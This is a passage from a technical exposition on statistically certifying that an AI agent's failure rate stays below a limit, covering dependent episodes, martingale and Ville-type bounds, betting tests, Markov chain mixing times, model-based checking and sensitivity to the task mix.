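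The probability that all 299 episodes are safe while their average p_i is at least 1% is therefore below 5%, regardless of how the episodes depend on each other. An agent with a constant p_i of 1% passes with probability just under 5%, so the bound cannot be much lower.

If the tester also allows some failures, dependence raises the number of episodes. The proof then replaces 1 − X_i with exp(−tX_i) and divides it by its conditional mean, 1 − p_i + p_i × exp(−t). With the best choice of t, the probability of seeing at most k failures in n episodes while the average p_i is at least theta is at most

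(n × theta/k)^k × ((1 − theta)/(1 − k/n))^(n − k),

provided that k/n is below theta. The table compares the resulting sample sizes for the 1% limit with the exact ones for i.i.d. episodes.

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed if i.i.d. | Episodes sufficient under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 | 573 |
| 2 | 628 | 767 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 1,981 |

The number of test episodes required when episodes are i.i.d. is too low for some dependent agents. For example, an agent might fail with probability 0.79% in each episode until its first failure, but be certain to fail in episode 473 if it has not failed before. After a first failure, it switches to the constant probability that makes its average p_i over the 473 episodes exactly 1%. This agent has at most one failure about 5.6% of the time, compared with 5.0% for an agent whose p_i is always 1%.

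### Why the hidden cause does not contradict this result

In the earlier example, a configuration file had a 6% chance of being faulty, and a faulty file made every episode fail. No number of clean episodes could certify that the marginal failure probability was at most 1%, but 299 clean episodes certify that the average p_i is at most 1%. These results are consistent because each p_i is conditional on the past and the marginal probability is not.

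If the past includes the state of the file, every p_i is 0 when the file is sound and 1 when it is faulty. In 94% of test series the file is sound, and the tester certifies an average that is zero. In the other 6% the file is faulty, so the first episode fails and the tester certifies nothing. The tester therefore never issues a false certificate about the average p_i, although the same certificates would be false if they were about the marginal probability.

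The conclusion is the same if the past contains only the observed outcomes. Then p_1 is 6%, but a safe first episode proves that the file is sound, so every later p_i is zero. The average over 299 clean episodes is about 0.02%.

The argument that no procedure can certify the marginal probability relies on a second agent, which is a good agent with an added hidden cause that raises the marginal probability above the limit. In series where the cause is absent, the second agent has the same p_i as the good agent, provided the past includes the fact that the cause is absent. Certifying the average p_i in those series is correct, so the argument does not apply to the average.

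### Freedman's inequality

David Freedman's inequality improves on Azuma-Hoeffding by using the variance that actually accumulates during the test. Given the past, the variance of episode i's outcome is p_i(1 − p_i). Let V be the sum of these conditional variances. In its usual modern form, Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that the sum of the Y_i reaches x while V is at most v by

exp(−x² / (2 × (v + x/3))).

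The tester cannot observe V, because it depends on the unknown p_i. But p_i(1 − p_i) is never greater than p_i, so V is at most the sum of the p_i, which is the quantity the tester wants to bound. Suppose the average p_i over 4,244 episodes is 1%. Then V is at most 42.4, and the Y_i must add up to about 17 for the observed failure rate to be 0.6%. The formula gives this a probability of at most 5%. A higher average would make such a low observed rate even less likely, so 4,244 episodes with a failure rate of at most 0.6% certify the 1% limit. The one-sided Azuma-Hoeffding bound requires 93,617 episodes to certify the same limit at that failure rate.

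With no failures, the same reasoning requires 799 episodes, compared with 299 for the product M_n. Freedman's inequality is therefore not the best choice for a count of failures, but it also covers outcomes other than 0 and 1, such as a score for the damage done in each episode. Howard and colleagues prove a bound of the same type that holds at all sample sizes at once.

### Ville's inequality and confidence sequences

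The bounds in the last section on stopping rules divided the error probability among all possible looks at the data. Jean Ville's inequality of 1939 makes this division unnecessary. It applies to supermartingales, quantities whose expected next value, given the past, is at most their present value. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta.

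To prove this, suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money, plays games that are fair or unfavourable, and stops on reaching 20 units. The gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 1/20, those cases alone would bring the expected wealth above 1.

Ville's inequality, applied to M_n, shows that a tester can check a clean run after every episode without loosening the limit. With 95% confidence, the average p_i over the first n episodes is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for every n at which the run is still clean. A tester who plans 299 episodes but runs out of money after 200 can report a limit of 1.49%. However, the tester must choose the starting point in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually record 299 clean episodes in a row even for an agent with a constant failure probability of 2%.

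A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the target simultaneously with the stated confidence. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the difference from ordinary confidence intervals is where the words "for all t" appear in the guarantee. An ordinary method guarantees that, for all sample sizes t, its interval contains the target with probability 95%, whereas a confidence sequence guarantees that, with probability 95%, its interval contains the target for all t. Howard and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at the time testing stops, whatever stopping rule the tester uses.

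Their simplest curved boundary for outcomes between 0 and 1 starts from the proof of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. For each t, the quantity exp(t × (Y_1 + … + Y_n) − n × t²/8) is a supermartingale. Each value of t gives a tight bound near one sample size and loose bounds elsewhere. Averaging the quantity over many values of t, with bell-shaped weights centred on zero, produces another supermartingale, and Ville's inequality turns it into a two-sided margin for the average p_i:

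(1/n) × square root of [(n/4 + rho) × ln((n/4 + rho)/(delta² × rho))].

The tester chooses the constant rho in advance to make the margin narrowest at a chosen sample size. With the best rho, the margin shrinks to one percentage point after 23,030 episodes, about 25% more than the 18,445 that the fixed-size test requires. At 10,000 episodes, tuning rho to that size gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single look and 3.3 for the method of Parmentier and Legay. Rho does not need to be chosen precisely. Howard and colleagues calculate that the boundary at 95% confidence, measured in standard deviations, grows only from about 3.0 to 3.6 if the test runs 100 times longer than planned.

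Their empirical-Bernstein sequence is much narrower for rare failures. It predicts each outcome from the earlier ones and adds up the squared prediction errors, so the tester does not need to know the variance. With the closed formula, a tester can certify the 1% limit after 1,491 episodes with no failures. If 0.6% of episodes fail, the margin falls to 0.4 percentage points after about 13,600 episodes. The Okamoto bound needs 115,278 episodes to reach the same margin and lets the tester check the results only once.

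Choe and Ramdas apply the same construction to 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019, a series that is clearly not i.i.d. They compare the win probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. Their 95% confidence sequence tracks the average difference in forecast quality as it changes, and shows that the betting odds were better on average over most of the period. The method assumes only that the scores lie within known bounds.

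*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* applies confidence sequences to systems in which a controller chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. Its tool needs on average 50 times fewer samples than earlier tools. According to the paper, most earlier methods use the full error probability each time they recompute their intervals, which invalidates their proofs. The paper's own method still assumes that the samples for each state and action are i.i.d.

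### Betting against the claim that the agent is unsafe

Ville's inequality also lets a tester design a test as a game. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and, before each episode, bets that the agent is safer than the limit theta, here 1%. After n episodes the tester's wealth is

W_n = (1 + lambda_1 × (theta − X_1)) × … × (1 + lambda_n × (theta − X_n)).

The stake lambda_i may depend on the past but not on the outcome of episode i. It lies between 0 and 1/(1 − theta), or about 1.01, so that wealth cannot become negative. A safe episode increases wealth slightly, and a failure reduces it sharply.

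Given the past, the expected value of factor i is 1 + lambda_i × (theta − p_i). Under the hypothesis that every p_i is at least theta, no factor has an expected value above 1, so wealth is a supermartingale and reaches 1/0.05 = 20 with probability at most 5%. The tester certifies the agent when wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call the wealth at a stopping time an e-value. Its mean is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

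The stake determines how the test treats failures. The table shows three constant stakes for the 1% limit.

| Stake (lambda) | Wealth multiplied after a failure by | Clean episodes needed to reach 20 | Extra safe episodes to offset a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.010 | 0 | 299 | cannot recover |
| 0.808 | 0.2 | 373 | 200 |
| 0.500 | 0.505 | 601 | 137 |

The largest possible stake reproduces the test that allows no failures. The stake of 0.808 reproduces Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1% against 0.2%. In general, if q is the failure probability under the safe hypothesis, the tester sets

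lambda = (theta − q) / (theta × (1 − theta)).

For theta = 1% and q = 0.2%, this is 0.008/0.0099, or 0.808. The tester's wealth then equals Wald's likelihood ratio after every episode. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves this equivalence but counts successes instead of failures.

A poorly chosen stake makes certification take more episodes but does not make the test unsound. In simulations for the same paper, the average time to certification ranged from 14.6 missions with a stake of 1.2375 to 403.9 with a stake of 0.125, while the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.71%. A tester who does not know which stake to use can divide the initial money among several. With four equal shares, total wealth is always at least a quarter of what it would have been if all the money had been bet using the best of the four stakes.

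The tester can also use bets to estimate a probability, by playing a separate game for each candidate value and keeping the values that have not been rejected in their games. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop this method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Li, Li and Dai (2023), in *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion*, describe its main construction as a "hedged capital process", which amounts to betting in both directions so that the interval has a lower and an upper end. The method estimates a single mean that stays the same after every past. For 0/1 outcomes, this implies i.i.d. episodes, so the intervals do not automatically cover a changing average p_i.

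The betting test also does not certify the marginal probability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* illustrates this with a system that either succeeds in every mission or fails in every mission, each with probability one half. Every mission has a marginal success probability of 50%, so the system does not exceed a limit of 50%. But if a tester bets that it does, with a stake of 1, each success multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.5, and eight successes bring it above 20. The tester therefore issues a certificate half the time instead of at most 5% of the time. Each of those certificates is correct as a statement about the p_i given the system's hidden state, because the conditional probability of success is 100% in a successful series.

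### What a winning bet shows

The betting test's null hypothesis is that every p_i is at least theta. Rejecting it shows only that some p_i was lower, which is a weak conclusion about an agent's safety. Choe and Ramdas call this the strong null and contrast it with the weak null, which concerns the average. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better than another every seventh day and much worse on all other days. The strong null here is that the first forecaster is never better. A powerful test will eventually reject it, even though that forecaster is clearly worse overall.

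The same can happen in a safety test that alternates between easy tasks, which the agent never fails, and hard tasks, which it fails 5% of the time. The tester bets the maximum stake on every easy task and nothing on the hard ones. After 299 tasks of each kind, wealth exceeds 20, although the average p_i is 2.5% and about 15 episodes have failed. The certificate correctly shows that some p_i were below 1%, but it does not show that their average was.

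A constant stake gives the stronger conclusion. Dividing each factor of W_n by its conditional mean, 1 + lambda × (theta − p_i), gives a product that is a martingale with mean 1, whatever the p_i are. If the average p_i up to episode n is at least theta, the product of the conditional means is at most 1 by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, so W_n cannot exceed this martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 while the average p_i so far is at least theta is at most 5%.

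Wald's test with the threshold of 20 is still valid without independence if the tester reads its certificate as a claim about the average p_i up to the stopping point. The same holds if the tester divides the initial money among several constant stakes. The proof fails when the stake varies, because the tester can then choose to bet only on episodes that are likely to be safe. Choe and Ramdas also keep the betting parameter fixed, or average over fixed values, in the e-process they construct for the weak null.

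Methods often change the stake between episodes to adapt to the agent. One of the confidence sequences in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* compares each candidate probability with the rate observed so far, which amounts to choosing a new stake after every sample. This is sound under the paper's assumption that samples are i.i.d. With dependent episodes, rejecting a candidate probability would show only that the p_i were not all equal to it.

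| Method | What a certificate for the 1% limit shows | When the tester may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Azuma-Hoeffding or Freedman | The average p_i over the test is at most 1% | At a sample size fixed in advance |
| Clean run of 299 episodes | The average p_i over the run is at most 1% | At 299 episodes, or earlier with a higher limit |
| Confidence sequence for the average, as in Howard and colleagues or Choe and Ramdas | The average p_i up to that point is at most 1% | At any time |
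| Betting with constant stakes, including Wald's test with threshold 20 | The average p_i up to the moment of certification is at most 1% | When wealth reaches 20 |
| Betting with changing stakes | At least one p_i was below 1% | When wealth reaches 20 |

A certificate about an average should state which episodes it covers. The software that accompanies *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* keeps a certificate in force once wealth reaches the threshold, and its developers tested this by following a certification with 340 consecutive failures. Under the paper's hypothesis, this is logically consistent, because later failures cannot change the fact that some earlier p_i met the limit. They also cannot change the average p_i up to certification. But a user who takes the certificate to describe the agent's present behaviour would be badly misled.

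### Asymptotic sequences for dependent data

The methods above guarantee their error rates at every sample size, but many are cautious. Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations*, object that confidence sequences based on concentration inequalities cover the target more often than they need to, and so take too long to reach a conclusion. They propose waiting through a burn-in period before looking at the results. After enough observations, a suitably scaled running sum behaves approximately like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose chance of crossing a given boundary can be calculated exactly.

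The method of Bibaut and colleagues applies to dependent data, and its error rate approaches the stated one as the burn-in period grows. But the hypothesis they test is that the conditional mean given the past is the same at every step. For 0/1 outcomes this hypothesis implies independence, so the error guarantee covers only i.i.d. episodes. The tolerance of dependence is useful for other kinds of data, such as the adjusted scores in the Netflix online experiments where they apply the method.

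*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) proposes sequences whose coverage is also approximate but whose width adapts to the variance of the data. Choe and Ramdas use a version for changing means, so this approach can address the average p_i. They say it gives up guaranteed coverage at small sample sizes in return for wider applicability and narrower intervals. *Confidence Horizons* distinguishes such sequences from exact ones that start late, which guarantee coverage from a stated sample size onwards, whereas asymptotic sequences provide no such sample size.

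That number can be large when failures are rare. As with the Chow-Robbins rule, the agent may complete the burn-in without a failure, which leaves the tester with no useful estimate of the variance. An asymptotic sequence may work well for tracking an agent that fails often, but certifying an agent after few or no failures requires a bound that holds at the sample size used.

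## Guarantees for agents whose past influence fades

A bound on the average p_i covers only the tested episodes and does not show how often the agent will fail over the next year. To estimate a long-run failure rate from one dependent series, the tester needs an assumption about how past episodes affect later ones. A natural assumption is that their influence fades. For example, a mistaken note in the agent's memory may cause several failures but stop mattering once the agent overwrites it. If influence fades quickly, a long series contains many nearly independent parts.

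### A chain in which failures cluster

The simplest model of fading influence is a Markov chain with two states, safe and failing, in which each episode's outcome depends only on the previous one. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of episodes in the long run, and successive outcomes have correlation rho = 0.9. After a failure, the next episode fails with probability 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 90.1%. After a safe episode, it fails with probability 0.01 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.1%. Failures therefore come in streaks of about ten, with about 1,000 safe episodes between streaks.

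A clean run of n episodes needs a safe first episode and then n − 1 steps from safe to safe, so its probability is

0.99 × 0.999^(n − 1).

At n = 299 episodes, the test for independent episodes has a 73% chance of certifying an agent whose long-run failure rate is just above 1%. That chance falls to 5% only at 2,986 episodes.

The clean run of 299 episodes still supports the claim that the average p_i was at most 1%. The claim is true, because p_1 is 1% and every later p_i is 0.1% during such a run. But the run contains no streaks of failures, which produce most of the long-run failure rate.

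The usual effective sample size follows from the variance. Outcomes k episodes apart have correlation rho^k. Adding up the covariances multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by about 1 + 2 × (rho + rho² + …), which equals (1 + rho)/(1 − rho). The effective sample size of n episodes is therefore

n × (1 − rho)/(1 + rho).

For rho = 0.9, this is n/19. A tester who multiplied 299 by 19 would ask for 5,681 clean episodes, nearly twice as many as the exact calculation requires. The excess arises because the variance depends on how many streaks occur and how much their lengths vary, while whether a run is clean depends only on whether any streak occurs.

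| Correlation between successive episodes | Average length of a failure streak | Clean episodes needed for the 1% limit | Number suggested by the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 299 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2.02 | 597 | 897 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 2,986 | 5,681 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 29,857 | 59,501 |

### Mixing time and spectral gap

A real agent has many more than two states, because its notes, files and tools can all differ. If a chain with finitely many states can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period, it settles into a stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time in each state. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probability of any set of states is within 0.25 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. In the two-state chain, the failure probability t episodes after a failure exceeds the long-run rate by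 0.99 × 0.9^t. This excess first drops below 0.25 at t = 14, so the mixing time is 14 episodes.

The spectral gap also measures this fading. It is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities, the largest of which is always 1. In the two-state chain the next eigenvalue is rho, so the gap is 1 − rho = 0.1. The gap is most useful for reversible chains, in which a step from state A to state B is as frequent in the long run as a step from B to A. Every two-state chain is reversible, but an agent that slowly fills its disk and then clears it in one step is not, because it rarely passes through the same states in the opposite order.

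Some agents never mix. The faulty configuration file on which every test of the marginal probability failed stays faulty forever, so the chain's later states always depend on its starting state. Assuming a finite mixing time rules out such causes. An agent that only adds to its memory never returns to an earlier state. The tester can still treat it as mixing if old notes stop affecting its behaviour, but must then define the state using only the information that still affects its behaviour.

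### Concentration bounds for Markov chains

In Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, the bound closest to Hoeffding's divides the exponent by at most nine mixing times. If the series starts in its stationary distribution, the observed failure rate misses the long-run rate by epsilon or more with probability at most

2 × exp(−2 × n × epsilon² / (9 × mixing time)).

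Paulin shows that the bound also holds when a hidden chain determines each episode's failure probability and the outcomes are independent given the hidden states. An agent's memory can serve as the hidden chain, so the tester needs only the outcomes and an upper limit on the memory's mixing time, and does not have to observe the agent's state. With a mixing time of 14, the one-sided version of the bound requires about 1.9 million failure-free episodes to certify the 1% limit, because it combines the factor of 126 with Hoeffding's worst-case variance.

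A second inequality uses the actual variance v = p(1 − p) and the spectral gap. For reversible chains, the probability of a miss is at most

2 × exp(−n × epsilon² × gap / (4v + 10 × C × epsilon)),

where C is the largest possible distance between an outcome and p, here 0.99. With a gap of 0.1, the one-sided version certifies the 1% limit after 41,521 clean episodes. Paulin has corrected the published proof, which was incomplete for infinite state spaces. For chains that are not reversible, he proves a similar inequality with a "pseudo spectral gap", calculated by combining several steps of the chain with the same steps in reverse.

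For a clean run, the tester can get a much tighter bound than either inequality gives. No reversible chain with a gap of at least 0.1 and a long-run failure rate of 1% makes a clean run more likely than the two-state chain does, so 2,986 episodes are enough for all of them.

1. Delete the failing states from the transition matrix, and let L be the largest eigenvalue of what remains. Starting from the stationary distribution, the chain avoids failure for n episodes with probability at most (1 − p) × L^(n − 1).
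2. Split any function that is zero on the failing states into its mean and a remainder with mean zero. One step of the chain preserves the mean's contribution and multiplies the remainder's by at most 1 − gap.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean accounts for at most a share 1 − p of the function's average square. Hence L is at most (1 − p) + p × (1 − gap), which equals 1 − p × gap.

*Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains* (Chung, Lam and colleagues, 2012) proves a relative bound that requires only the mixing time T and covers chains that are not reversible. T is measured here to a distance of 1/8 instead of 1/4. If the series starts in the stationary distribution, the probability of a clean run is at most c × exp(−n × p/(72T)). The paper does not specify the constant c, so a tester cannot calculate a certificate from the bound. Even if c were 1, the two-state chain, for which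 T is 20, would need about 431,000 clean episodes.

The starting state also matters. A freshly reset agent has an empty memory, which may be very rare later on. If the chain spends 0.01% of its time in the starting state, the bound of Chung and colleagues becomes 100 times as large. With c = 1, offsetting this would take about 2.5 times as many clean episodes.

Any bound based only on the mixing time T must divide the sample size by T, up to a constant factor. Chung and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain that has two equally common states and switches between them with probability about 1/T at each step. The chain stays in its starting state for n steps with probability about exp(−n/T), and in that case the observed rate of each state is 0% or 100%, although the long-run rate is 50%.

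### Splitting the series into blocks

Blocking is an older way to handle fading dependence. The tester cuts the series into blocks and uses only blocks separated by long gaps. These blocks are nearly independent, and the tester adds a small error for each gap. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, attribute the technique to Bernstein's 1927 work.

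In the simplest version, each block is a single episode. Suppose the tester knows that the mixing time is at most 14.

1. Each further mixing time at least halves the distance from the stationary distribution. After ten mixing times, or 140 episodes, the distance is at most 1/1,024, or about 0.098 percentage points.
2. The tester uses only episodes 140, 280, 420 and so on. Whatever happened earlier, each of these has a failure probability within 0.098 percentage points of the long-run rate. If the long-run rate is at least 1%, each fails with probability at least 0.902%.
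3. The probability that m such episodes are all safe is therefore at most (1 − 0.00902)^m, which falls below 5% at m = 331.

The test takes 331 × 140 = 46,340 episodes, and the tester ignores more than 99% of them. But the certificate holds from any starting state, even if the chain is not reversible. The tester must choose the spacing in advance, because a spacing chosen after seeing the results could skip the failures.

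Chung and colleagues use every episode by dividing the series into T interleaved groups, so that episodes 1, T + 1, 2T + 1 and so on form one group and episodes 2, T + 2, 2T + 2 and so on form another. Consecutive episodes within a group are far enough apart for most of the influence of the chain's past to fade. The proof averages the exponentials in Markov's inequality over the groups, which avoids the factor of T that would come from adding the groups' error probabilities.

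If outcomes m or more episodes apart are independent, Paulin's bound needs about 4m times as many episodes as Hoeffding's. Even an agent that reads only the transcripts of its last ten episodes may not meet this condition, because it can copy a mistake from an old transcript into a new one, and the mistake can then persist indefinitely.

### Estimating the mixing time from the test itself

All these calculations require a bound on the mixing time or the spectral gap, which a tester rarely knows. Hsu and colleagues give a procedure for computing a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single series, without prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. It applies to reversible, finite-state chains whose states the tester can observe. The width of the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the series.

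Estimating the gap to a given relative accuracy takes a long series. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps is proportional to 1/(gap × the long-run probability of the rarest state). Hsu and colleagues also prove that, for some chains with d states, every method needs a number of steps at least proportional to d × log(d)/gap. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe an agent's memory, d is about a million.

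A short series may not be enough to estimate the gap of even a two-state chain if one state is rare. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any estimator given at most 250 steps, there is a two-state chain whose rarer state has a long-run probability of at least 0.1% and whose gap the estimator misses by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. The chain may never enter the rare state in that time, in which case the data contain no information about how quickly it leaves that state.

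The same problem affects a safety test. The three agents in the table start in the safe state and begin a failure streak with probability 0.1% after each safe episode. They differ only in how long their streaks last.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Correlation | Long-run failure rate | Chance of 299 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 90.1% | 0.9 | 1% | 74% |
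| 99.99% | 0.999 | 91% | 74% |

A run without failures, however long, gives the same evidence for all three agents. It puts an upper limit on a, the probability that a streak of failures starts, but the long-run failure rate is a/(a + b), where b is the probability that a streak ends after each failure. The tester therefore needs separate evidence about b.

A tester can get that evidence by deliberately putting the agent into the failing state, for example by planting the mistaken note in its memory, and counting the episodes until it recovers. Hsu and colleagues note that the mixing time is much easier to test when the tester can restart the chain from any chosen state. But a tester can plant only the faults that someone has thought of, and an agent that recovers quickly from those may still never recover from some other fault.

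### Building a model from the test data

A tester can calculate the failure probability from estimates of how the agent moves between states, instead of counting failed episodes. Suppose the agent can delete the protected file only after opening its folder. The probability of a deletion is then the probability of opening the folder multiplied by the probability of a deletion once the folder is open. In 100 ordinary episodes, the agent opens the folder five times, so the 97.5% Clopper-Pearson upper limit for opening it is 11.3%. The tester then starts 40 more episodes with the folder already open and sees no deletion, so the 97.5% upper limit for a deletion from that state is 8.8%. The product of the two limits is just under 1%, so the tester can certify the 1% limit at 95% confidence with 140 episodes, whereas the clean-run test needs 299.

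This saving depends on the Markov property. If the agent is more likely to delete files when it opens the folder by itself than when the tester opens it, the 40 extra episodes measure the wrong probability. Younes raised the same objection to reusing parts of a log.

The general method works on Markov decision processes, in which someone chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. The actions can represent the choices of users or attackers. Simple episode counting cannot handle these choices unless the tester assigns them probabilities.

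1. Sample: run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each possible successor.
2. Infer: calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability.
3. Solve: find the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a failure that are consistent with those intervals, assuming that the actions are the ones most likely to cause it.

If the gap between the highest and lowest values is too wide, the tester collects more samples and repeats the steps.

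*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* reports that most earlier methods mishandle this repetition by reusing their whole error probability in each round. Their proofs assume that only the last round matters, but which round is last also depends on the data. This flaw invalidates the proofs but does not show that past results were wrong. The paper found no existing tool with Hoeffding intervals that consistently fails in practice, probably because the Hoeffding bound is so cautious.

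One earlier approach, from 2019, divides the error probability among rounds, halving the share each time. This works only if the sample size grows quickly from round to round. If a tester recomputed a Hoeffding interval every 100 samples and halved the error probability each time, the margin would never fall below 5.9 percentage points, because the stricter confidence level would cancel the benefit of the extra data.

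The tester can fix this by first dividing the error probability among the state-action pairs, then using one confidence sequence for each pair. With 20 pairs and a total error probability of 5%, each pair gets 0.25%, and its intervals hold however often the tester checks them. The tester can therefore recalculate the failure probability after every sample and concentrate on the states that affect it most. The most efficient version bounds the expected value of the next state directly, without first bounding each transition probability.

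The reported 50-fold average saving compares the 2019 approach with whichever of 20 methods needed the fewest samples on each of 16 benchmark models. The 2019 approach was reimplemented for this comparison because the original code divided the error probability incorrectly. The best single method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, so it used about 38 times fewer than the 2019 approach. The older three-step procedure needed 5.9 times as many when it used Clopper-Pearson intervals and a slower division of the error probability. Better statistics within the old procedure thus account for much of the improvement, though the new method still needs between four and five times fewer samples. None of the benchmark models is a language-model agent.

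### Why the tester must know which transitions are possible

If the tester does not know which states can follow which, an unseen transition can completely change the probability being estimated. The paper's example is a coin that someone tosses until it shows heads. The probability that heads eventually appears is 100% if heads has any positive probability on each toss, and 0% if heads is impossible. A tester who has seen only tails cannot tell which case holds, no matter how many tosses they have observed.

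Knowing the possible successors of every state removes this problem, as does knowing a minimum for all nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose the minimum is 1%, and a state has led to the same successor 299 times in a row. If another successor existed, the probability of missing it every time would be below 5%. One can instead assume a known mixing time, but according to the paper, limits calculated in advance grow exponentially with the size of the system.

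A language model rarely has a useful minimum transition probability, because it usually gives even very strange continuations a tiny positive probability. A limit on episode length helps, because an unseen transition with a probability of one in a million per step adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the failure probability of a 200-step episode. The tester can therefore list the expected successors of each state before testing, count any other successor as a failure, and use the test data to put an upper bound on how often unlisted successors occur.

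### A chain learned from language-model agents

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies model estimation to language-model agents that do household tasks. It describes each state by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Experts specify which transitions are possible, and the method gives each one a positive estimated probability even if no recorded run contains it. The paper's theorem states that, after enough runs, the failure probability calculated from the learned chain is within epsilon of the true chain's value with probability at least 1 − delta.

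The proof divides delta equally among the states and requires enough visits to each state for every estimated transition probability to be within epsilon/B of the true one. The error in the final answer is at most B times the largest transition error, so it is at most epsilon.

For a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 runs each, with B ranging from 1 to 481. They used 30 runs per task and do not claim to have certified the learned chains. A 1% limit would need a narrower margin, and narrowing it to one percentage point would take roughly 10 to 100 times as many runs if B stayed the same.

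The learning procedure also checks after every run whether it has enough data. The proof relies on a 2020 theorem by Bazille and colleagues for the error probability when the procedure stops. Unless that theorem allows for repeated checks, the procedure uses the same error allowance more than once, so the total error probability can exceed it.

The theorem also makes a more basic assumption, that the abstract states form a Markov chain, but Wang and colleagues describe the agent's actions as depending on its whole interaction history. Both can be true only if the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects future risk. Suppose that in half of all episodes the user mentions a parcel at the door before the agent turns on the stove. If the agent remembers the parcel, it leaves the stove unattended too long with probability 20%, and if it never heard about the parcel, it always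 stays. The state is "stove on, agent in kitchen" in both cases, so the learned chain gives both a failure probability of 10%. More runs would bring the estimate closer to 10%, which is wrong for both cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from an inadequate choice of states.

The learned chain can still give the right overall failure rate even if the states are not Markov. If the tester estimates every transition from complete episodes, without adding artificial counts for unseen transitions, the chain reproduces the average number of visits to each state. Its failure probability from the start therefore equals the share of episodes that failed, which the tester could get by simply counting failures. The model's advantages over counting are that it can start episodes in chosen states, try different actions and predict risk partway through an episode,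 and all of these need the Markov property.

Adding the agent's memory to the state can restore that property. If the state includes the full conversation, all stored notes and the whole environment, and the model's weights are fixed, nothing else in the past can affect what happens next. But the agent will almost never visit the same state twice, so the tester cannot estimate transition probabilities. Even adding ten yes-or-no facts about memory can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

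A tester can look for missing facts by comparing what happens after different histories that lead to the same abstract state. A clear difference proves that the state is too coarse, but when failures are rare, finding no difference is only weak evidence that the state is detailed enough. If one history leads to a deletion with probability 2% and another never does, the tester needs 149 visits to the state after the risky history for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

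## Agents and tasks that change between episodes

The methods for fading influence assume that the agent has a stable long-run failure rate. An agent whose tasks, tools or instructions keep changing may have no such rate. A tester can still bound its average failure probability during the test, but needs further information to say anything about other tasks or later episodes.

### Independent episodes with unequal probabilities

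Suppose 90% of the test tasks are easy, with a failure probability of 0.1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 9.1%. The average failure probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this average if the episodes are independent.

The exact sample sizes also remain valid. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) relies on a theorem that Hoeffding proved in 1956. Under this theorem, independent episodes with a given average failure probability are most likely to produce k or fewer failures when they all have the same probability, provided k is at least one below the expected number of failures. Unequal probabilities reduce the variance of the count, which makes a misleadingly low count less likely. The fixed-size tests that allow one failure in 473 episodes, or ten in 1,693, therefore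 certify the average at 95% confidence.

One-sided Clopper-Pearson limits can fail when episodes have different failure probabilities, but this hardly matters for safety certificates, which use the upper limit on the failure probability. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* shows that, at the usual confidence levels, this limit needs correcting only when all episodes but one have failed, and a tester would not issue a certificate after that many failures. The lower limit needs correcting after exactly one failure. At 95% confidence with n episodes, it should then be 0.05/n instead of about 0.0513/n.

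### When users bring a different mix of tasks

The 1% average applies only to the tested mix of tasks. If half of the users' tasks are hard, the same agent fails in 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 9.1% = 4.6% of episodes.

Language models can show differences of this size. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Its simple weighted average is therefore about 87% if 90% of the questions resemble the first test, and about 59% if 90% resemble the second. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly varied one test's share of the mix from 10% to 90%. GPT-4o's inferred reliability changed clearly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed relatively stable. The mixes were illustrative, so these results show how sensitive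 each model's reliability is to the mix, but not how reliable either model is for real users.

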